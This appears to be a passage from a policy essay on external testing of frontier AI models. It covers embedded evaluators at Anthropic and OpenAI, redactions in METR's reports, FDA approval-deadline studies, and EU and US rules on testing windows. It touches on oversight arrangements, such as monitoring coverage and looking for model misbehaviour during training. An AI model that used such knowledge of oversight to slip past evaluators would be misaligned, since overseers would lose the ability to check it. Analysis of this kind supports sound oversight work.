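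In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which includes the dropped pledge. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of the company's decisions, including its delay of Mythos and its strict filtering of biological requests. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these decisions. They show that a company can hold back without having promised to. But unless a company has promised to pause under stated conditions, outsiders cannot tell whether it has missed a pause.

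### Embedded evaluators: the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company with the access of an employee. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and used the phrase "employee-like access". Neither gave a date for doing this, but the phrase sets a fairly clear standard. An employee can usually look things up without asking for each document, talk to colleagues, and read their messages to one another.

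Apollo Research gave its reasons for wanting this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published later that month. The paper argues that testing a final checkpoint comes too late to catch incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an evaluator who receives only the model cannot check those procedures.

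The negotiations were difficult. The Reuters story *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, carried by CNA, says both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

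Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day, 33 days after Amodei's pledge. Six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI took 65 days, announcing agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The agreement with Apollo Research is the easiest to compare with METR's, because Apollo published its own account in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

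| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | What Apollo needs to examine agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and items OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
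| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Right to explain redactions | Yes, and to say whether they were justified | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

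Anthropic's terms come close to what Amodei promised. The largest exception concerns details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will still generally try to share these details when they really matter. To reduce the risk of leaks, the METR team works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

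These terms do not apply to every evaluator. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Anthropic has listed freedom to publish as one of four things an evaluator of advanced models needs, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access. SecureBio's arrangement is inadequate by that standard, although CNA reports that Anthropic will consider expanding it after the current review.

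Most of these details come from Anthropic's own announcement, so the verdict "kept so far" is provisional. It would be firmer if METR published something critical under the new terms.

### How far OpenAI's agreements go

OpenAI's assessors get access that outsiders have rarely had. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

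The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is less useful as an independent check.

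The limits on talking to staff are the clearest difference from what Altman promised. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, says Apollo can speak only to authorised employees selected by OpenAI. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a rushed test therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, which is likely to discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from.

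Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But OpenAI can still delay or weaken a finding that rests mainly on what its staff know.

In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story from Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Korbak knows the subject well, but he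 is not a neutral witness because OpenAI had recently fired him.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. This is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, but it does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access before the company knew what it could offer.

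OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord of September, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. As thezvi notes, the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The agreements may fulfil the promise in the accord but fall short of Altman's pledge. They do not meet the standard of employee-equivalent access that Apollo set out in September, although Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

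### What redactions do to a report

METR's earlier work with Anthropic gives some idea of how publication rights operate in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under old terms that let Anthropic block publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had relatively little confidential material to reveal.

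METR had far more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and also interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, says that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

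Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and help others go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He also said that this work began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

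Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that study, whereas the October terms for the embedded team limit redactions to narrow categories. The heavy redactions therefore do not breach the September pledge. But McCandlish's reasons would apply equally to an embedded team's findings, and a category such as details of training could cover a lot of evidence. Evaluators with deeper access are likely to base more of their conclusions on information they cannot publish.

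METR handled the problem well by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they still have to trust its judgement. Anthropic also let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders would have found it very hard to reach that conclusion from Anthropic's public documents alone.

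## Making a testing window binding

A company that sets its own testing window can shorten it under pressure to launch, and voluntary commitments have done little to prevent this. A government could fix the window in law. Drug regulators have long experience with two similar arrangements. They let some drugs go on sale before testing ends, and they work to deadlines when they review drugs. Hundreds of drugs have gone through each arrangement, so the evidence is much better than any available for AI models.

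### Selling a drug before the last trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after trials show that it helps patients. Since 1992 it has also offered accelerated approval, a quicker route for drugs that treat serious diseases better than existing treatments do. The maker can rely on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, if it is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to check that the benefit is real. The maker usually runs this trial while selling the drug, on a timetable agreed with the FDA. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw approval. An AI developer makes a similar bargain when it releases a model after a week of tests and promises to keep testing.

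In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department checked how well drug makers had kept to their timetables for confirmatory trials. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers all 278 applications to which the FDA's drug centre had granted accelerated approval by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of those 35 had trials between five and nearly twelve years late.

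The other 69 applications with unfinished trials were still within their timetables. The late ones were about 13% of all 278. The true share of makers that missed a date is probably higher, because this figure leaves out trials that finished late. Some delays have innocent causes, and BioPharma Dive lists changes in the standard of care and in who owns a drug among the main ones.

The 35 late applications covered 18 drugs. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on these drugs from 2018 to 2021. Spending on this scale, an average of about $250 million per drug per year, helps to explain why a regulator loses leverage once a product is on sale.

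Suppose a drug would earn *R* a year and has a probability *q* of failing its confirmatory trial. If the maker must finish the trial before selling the drug, each year of delay costs it about (1 − *q*)*R* in lost sales. If the drug is already on sale, each year of delay earns the maker about *qR*, because a failed trial would have ended those sales. With *R* at $250 million and *q* at 40%, a year's delay costs the maker $150 million before approval and earns it $100 million afterward. These figures leave out the cost of the trial and the value of a good result in persuading doctors, so a maker that expects to succeed may still hurry, but makers whose drugs are most likely to fail have the most to gain from waiting.

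HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a later review by the same office, examined 24 approvals and found problems with three. According to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025), the FDA had approved all three drugs despite concerns from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. Two, including the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, have since left the market, and the trial of the third is delayed. These cases show that a promise of later testing can make it easier to approve a product despite doubts from people who have examined it. The FDA handled the other 21 approvals consistently, so the whole pathway isn't necessarily unsound.

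The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency approves a drug. The maker then has to find trial sites and patients while it is still eager for approval. The law also set out a procedure for withdrawing drugs, which the FDA used for its final decision on the blood-cancer drug Pepaxto (AJMC interview, 2025). Starting a trial early removes one common way of delaying it, though the trial may still finish late.

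An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer begin a limited preview only if external evaluators already had the final checkpoint and a date for delivering their results. General release could depend on those results. This would be stricter than accelerated approval, which lets a drug reach the whole market before the trial ends.

### Decisions made just before a deadline

The FDA's experience with review deadlines gives some idea of what happens when reviewers run out of time. Until 1992 the agency had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and patients and companies complained that it was too slow. Congress then let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, on condition that it reviewed nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for urgent drugs and twelve months, later shortened to ten, for others. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens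 of millions of dollars in fees.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines later had more safety problems. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3% of the rest.

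The FDA objected that it could not replicate the study's numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter had counted only 88 of 314 drugs in that group, so he and the FDA were evidently classifying drugs differently. If Throckmorton was right, approval near the deadline was normal and not a sign that reviewers had rushed.

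Carpenter accepted that the FDA had found mistakes but said the agency's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. His corrected rates were 15% for the 88 drugs and 5% for the other 226. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2 to 18 percentage points, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. When he added data up to 2007, the rates were 20% and 9.7%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. The gap stayed at about ten points, but the ratio between the rates fell from three to two. The FDA maintained that its records showed no statistically significant difference.

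A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by showing that the deadlines had changed when the FDA made its decisions. After 1992, an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. Two months after the deadline, the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the FDA had deadlines, the sixth month had been one of the least likely times for an approval.

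The researchers then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. They allowed for the disease each drug treated, whether it was urgent, how many similar drugs existed and how experienced its maker was. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. These figures compare odds rather than probabilities, so if 5% of other drugs received a warning, about 15% of the deadline drugs would. The estimate for withdrawals is probably less reliable, because regulators withdraw few drugs.

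Carpenter and his co-authors suggest that the harm arises in the last stage of a review, when reviewers should be settling the wording of warnings and planning how to manage known risks. They also point out that an agency's missed deadline is obvious at once, while a bad decision may take years to come to light. An AI company faces the same imbalance before a launch. It should probably protect the last stage of testing most carefully, when staff read the results and choose safeguards.

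Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the 2012 findings in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the study contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the pattern). When they corrected the data set and added more of these variables, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was wholly disinterested.

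The most obvious confounder is difficulty. A drug with confusing safety data takes longer to review and may therefore reach the deadline, and it may also be more likely to cause problems later, however much time reviewers have. Carpenter's team tried to adjust for this, but measures such as urgency and novelty capture difficulty only partly. If difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many problems as those approved just before it. The main comparison in the 2012 paper cannot test this, because it groups drugs approved after the deadline with those approved well before it.

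Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of the dispute by looking at informal deadlines. They found that drug approvals around the world rise in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, even where no rule or budget gives regulators a reason to hurry. Drugs approved at these times had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. This is a correlation, but there is no obvious reason why difficult drugs would be ready for approval just before a holiday.

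These studies suggest that rushed decisions probably do harm, though how much is unknown. They also suggest that an AI company without a legal deadline can create one for itself, for example by planning a launch for its developer conference. According to the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, the Cohen team proposes either spreading approvals more evenly through the year or putting some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review. An AI developer could add a similar review by having someone who did not work on the launch re-examine the test results each time before it widens the release.

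### Where the comparison with AI fails

Studies of FDA drug reviews may underestimate the effect of time pressure on AI releases. FDA reviewers work for a public body that earns nothing from selling the drug, whereas the executives who can shorten testing at an AI company also gain from the launch.

In other respects, a hosted AI model is easier to control than a drug. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, while a regulator usually needs months or years to withdraw a medicine. Late testing can therefore do more good for a hosted model than for a drug, if somebody is ready to act on the results. It can do much less once people have downloaded a model's weights.

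AI models also stay in use for less time than drugs. A drug may be sold for decades, so a confirmatory trial that finishes three years late can still help many patients. An AI developer may replace its model within three months. If the developer finishes a promised test after most customers have moved to the next model, the results can no longer affect the decision they were meant to inform, although they may improve later tests. Tests after release therefore need deadlines measured in weeks.

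Waiting also usually does less harm to AI customers than to patients. Accelerated approval exists because some patients will die before a full drug trial ends. Most customers waiting for a better coding assistant lose some convenience or income, though a model that helps hospitals repair software flaws could be urgent. A drug mainly endangers the people who take it, but a model can also harm people who never used it, so users' consent cannot justify the risk.

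Nobody could yet repeat Carpenter's study for AI. No public body records severe failures by model the way the FDA records black-box warnings. Even with such records, a study would need about 140 rushed releases and 140 unhurried ones to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between failure rates of 15% and 5%. Published testing windows cover little more than a dozen models.

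### What the law now requires

The European Union comes closest to setting a legal minimum for testing. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU to test those models and reduce the risks, wherever the companies are based. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It does not specify how long testing should take.

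That detail is in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test advanced models.

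The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) requires a company to confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. The company must also finish a full assessment of the systemic risks by then, though it can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. For most external evaluations, the code treats at least 20 business days as adequate.

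The company also has to write a report for the Commission's AI Office on the model, its risks and its safeguards. This report must generally be ready before the model goes on the market, according to *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the code published by Zacherl (2025), who helped to draft it. The company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and has an interim report in the meantime. This is a sensible concession for paperwork, but officials may not see the full evidence until three weeks after customers get the model.

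According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can also skip external evaluation if its model is already "proven comparably safe" or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception makes sense for small updates like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but a company under pressure may overstate how similar its new model is to the old one. The second lets a company avoid evaluation by starting its search late, unless the AI Office checks when the search began.

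The code also leaves open what kind of access evaluators should get. Access should be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what these mean in practice. Twenty days with an ordinary chat interface would be much less useful than 20 days with a version that does not refuse harmful requests. Most of the deadlines also depend on when a model goes on the market, so they come too late for internal use.

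The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code says that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, so a company could give evaluators 20 days and still break the law by ignoring their findings.

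California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and sets no minimum testing time. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which partly fills the gap in the European deadlines.

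The most useful part of SB 53 for testing time is that a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own framework. If a company's framework promised evaluators 20 working days with the final checkpoint, California could enforce that promise. But the company could still shorten the window, launch the model and tell the public afterwards, because it has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. The risk of a penalty also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep exact numbers out of the framework.

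New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for companies to voluntarily give the federal government access to new models for up to 30 days. Earlier drafts reportedly set the limit at 90 days. OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 began later in June. The US maximum is about as long as the European minimum, because any 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays.

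| Rule | Who is bound | What they owe | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk; the code binds only signatories | Risk assessment, external evaluation with two exceptions, model report | Assessment before the model goes on the market, usually with 20 business days for evaluators | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, or an order to withdraw the model |
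| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework and a report on each new model | Report at or before release | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety plans and incident reports | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
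| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody, as access is voluntary | Early access for the government | Up to 30 days | None |

The size of the penalty matters because a company can gain a lot by launching early. Suppose that releasing a model 14 days sooner brings in $5 million a day in extra profit, or $70 million in total. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught and fined, the fine must exceed $140 million for the early launch to lose money on average. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million.

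Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and companies also obey the law to protect their reputation and avoid lawsuits. Still, the example suggests that the state penalties are large enough to make companies publish documents but too small to make them postpone a valuable launch. The EU's strongest power is to order a model withdrawn, because that could cost the company more than any of these fines.

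### Publishing the time without fixing it

Governments and customers could also ask companies to disclose how long testing took, without setting a minimum. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. One item on the standard's checklist is whether the developer's report states "the length of time allowed for interpreting results before deployment".

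This period differs from the time testers had with the model, since an evaluator with a 20-day window might deliver results the night before launch. A line in each system card would have shown readers how long Anthropic had to consider UK AISI's findings on Claude Opus 4.5, and how long OpenAI had to consider its own results on GPT-4o. If Carpenter's team is right that deadlines cause harm in the last stage of a review, this is the most useful period to disclose.

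Other items on the checklist make it harder to present the testing time misleadingly. Developers should name the exact version they tested, which would reveal whether they spent that time on an early checkpoint. They should also say what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, whether they wrote that down beforehand, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. Where details could help an attacker, the standard suggests giving them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from it.

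STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests were, a limit its designers acknowledge. A company that honestly reported giving its staff one afternoon to interpret the results would satisfy the item about time. The first version covers only question sets about chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and her co-authors say extending it to areas such as hacking would be fairly easy.

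AEF-1, a standard published in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues. These include enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is examining. Like the EU code, AEF-1 does not say exactly which kind of access each evaluation needs. But a small evaluator can cite a shared standard when a developer offers poor terms, and the standard can save days of negotiation that would often shorten the testing window.

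Disclosing the length of a testing window takes little effort, and a government can require it before anyone knows what the minimum should be. The disclosures could also provide the data for setting that minimum later. However, disclosure only changes behaviour if someone reacts to a short window. A large customer could wait a month before adopting a model if testers had less than two weeks with it, or a regulator could use the length of the window to choose which models to inspect. Otherwise, companies may learn that they can publish an embarrassingly short window without consequences.

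### A minimum, a maximum or both

A minimum window protects testing time when a model is late and the launch date is fixed. Its main weakness is that people may comply with the number and forget its purpose. A developer could give evaluators an early checkpoint for 20 days, replace it in the last week, and still claim to have met the rule. Managers might also treat 20 days as enough for every model, including one with an ability nobody has seen before.

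Restarting the clock whenever the checkpoint changes would stop this, but it could be too strict. For example, another 20 business days from when METR heard of the possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have run until about 10 December 2025, three weeks after METR published its report on what was only a modest update. A better rule would require a shorter period, perhaps five working days, for repeating the most important tests on the final version, and would reserve a few days after the evaluators report.

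A maximum window protects developers from a regulator or evaluator who never finishes, and it gives customers a date to plan around. But it puts testers under the same pressure as the FDA's reviewers to settle doubtful questions as time runs out. If the developer may launch anyway when the window ends, as it may under the American order, it has little reason to help testers who are slow. The FDA can miss its deadline for one application in ten and still meet its overall target, which leaves some room for hard cases. In 2008 it also began to relax its time goals.

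A rule could combine the two limits by guaranteeing evaluators 20 working days and setting an expected end after 30. It could allow an extension only if an evaluator explains in writing which unanswered question could change the decision, and the extension should have its own end date. The people asking for more time would bear some burden of proof, but far less than if they had to prove that the model is dangerous.

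A fixed minimum also requires enough evaluators. Suppose five large developers each release five models a year and each model needs 20 days of testing. That is 500 days of work, enough to occupy more than two teams working 220 days a year. If the models need a separate team for each of biology, hacking, sabotage and automated research, the total rises to about nine teams. Launches tend to come close together, so busy periods would require more. If evaluators are scarce, companies will rely on the European exception for companies that cannot find any, and the minimum will apply least during those busy periods.

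A fixed testing window would be harder on small developers than on large ones, because a small developer may have only one product and little cash to cover the wait. The EU code lets small and medium-sized firms give less detail in their model reports, and California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. It is reasonable to reduce paperwork for small firms, but harder to justify reducing their testing time, because the danger depends on what a model can do, and a small company can release a dangerous one. A government could instead pay for the evaluation or let small firms use test results from a similar model.

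A longer testing window delays each new model but does not have to make releases less frequent. If every model spends an extra two weeks in testing while the developer works on the next, customers get each one two weeks later, and the delay does not grow with each release. This holds only if testing does not take staff and computing power away from development. The delay would matter most for models that help defenders, who could get early access through a limited preview.
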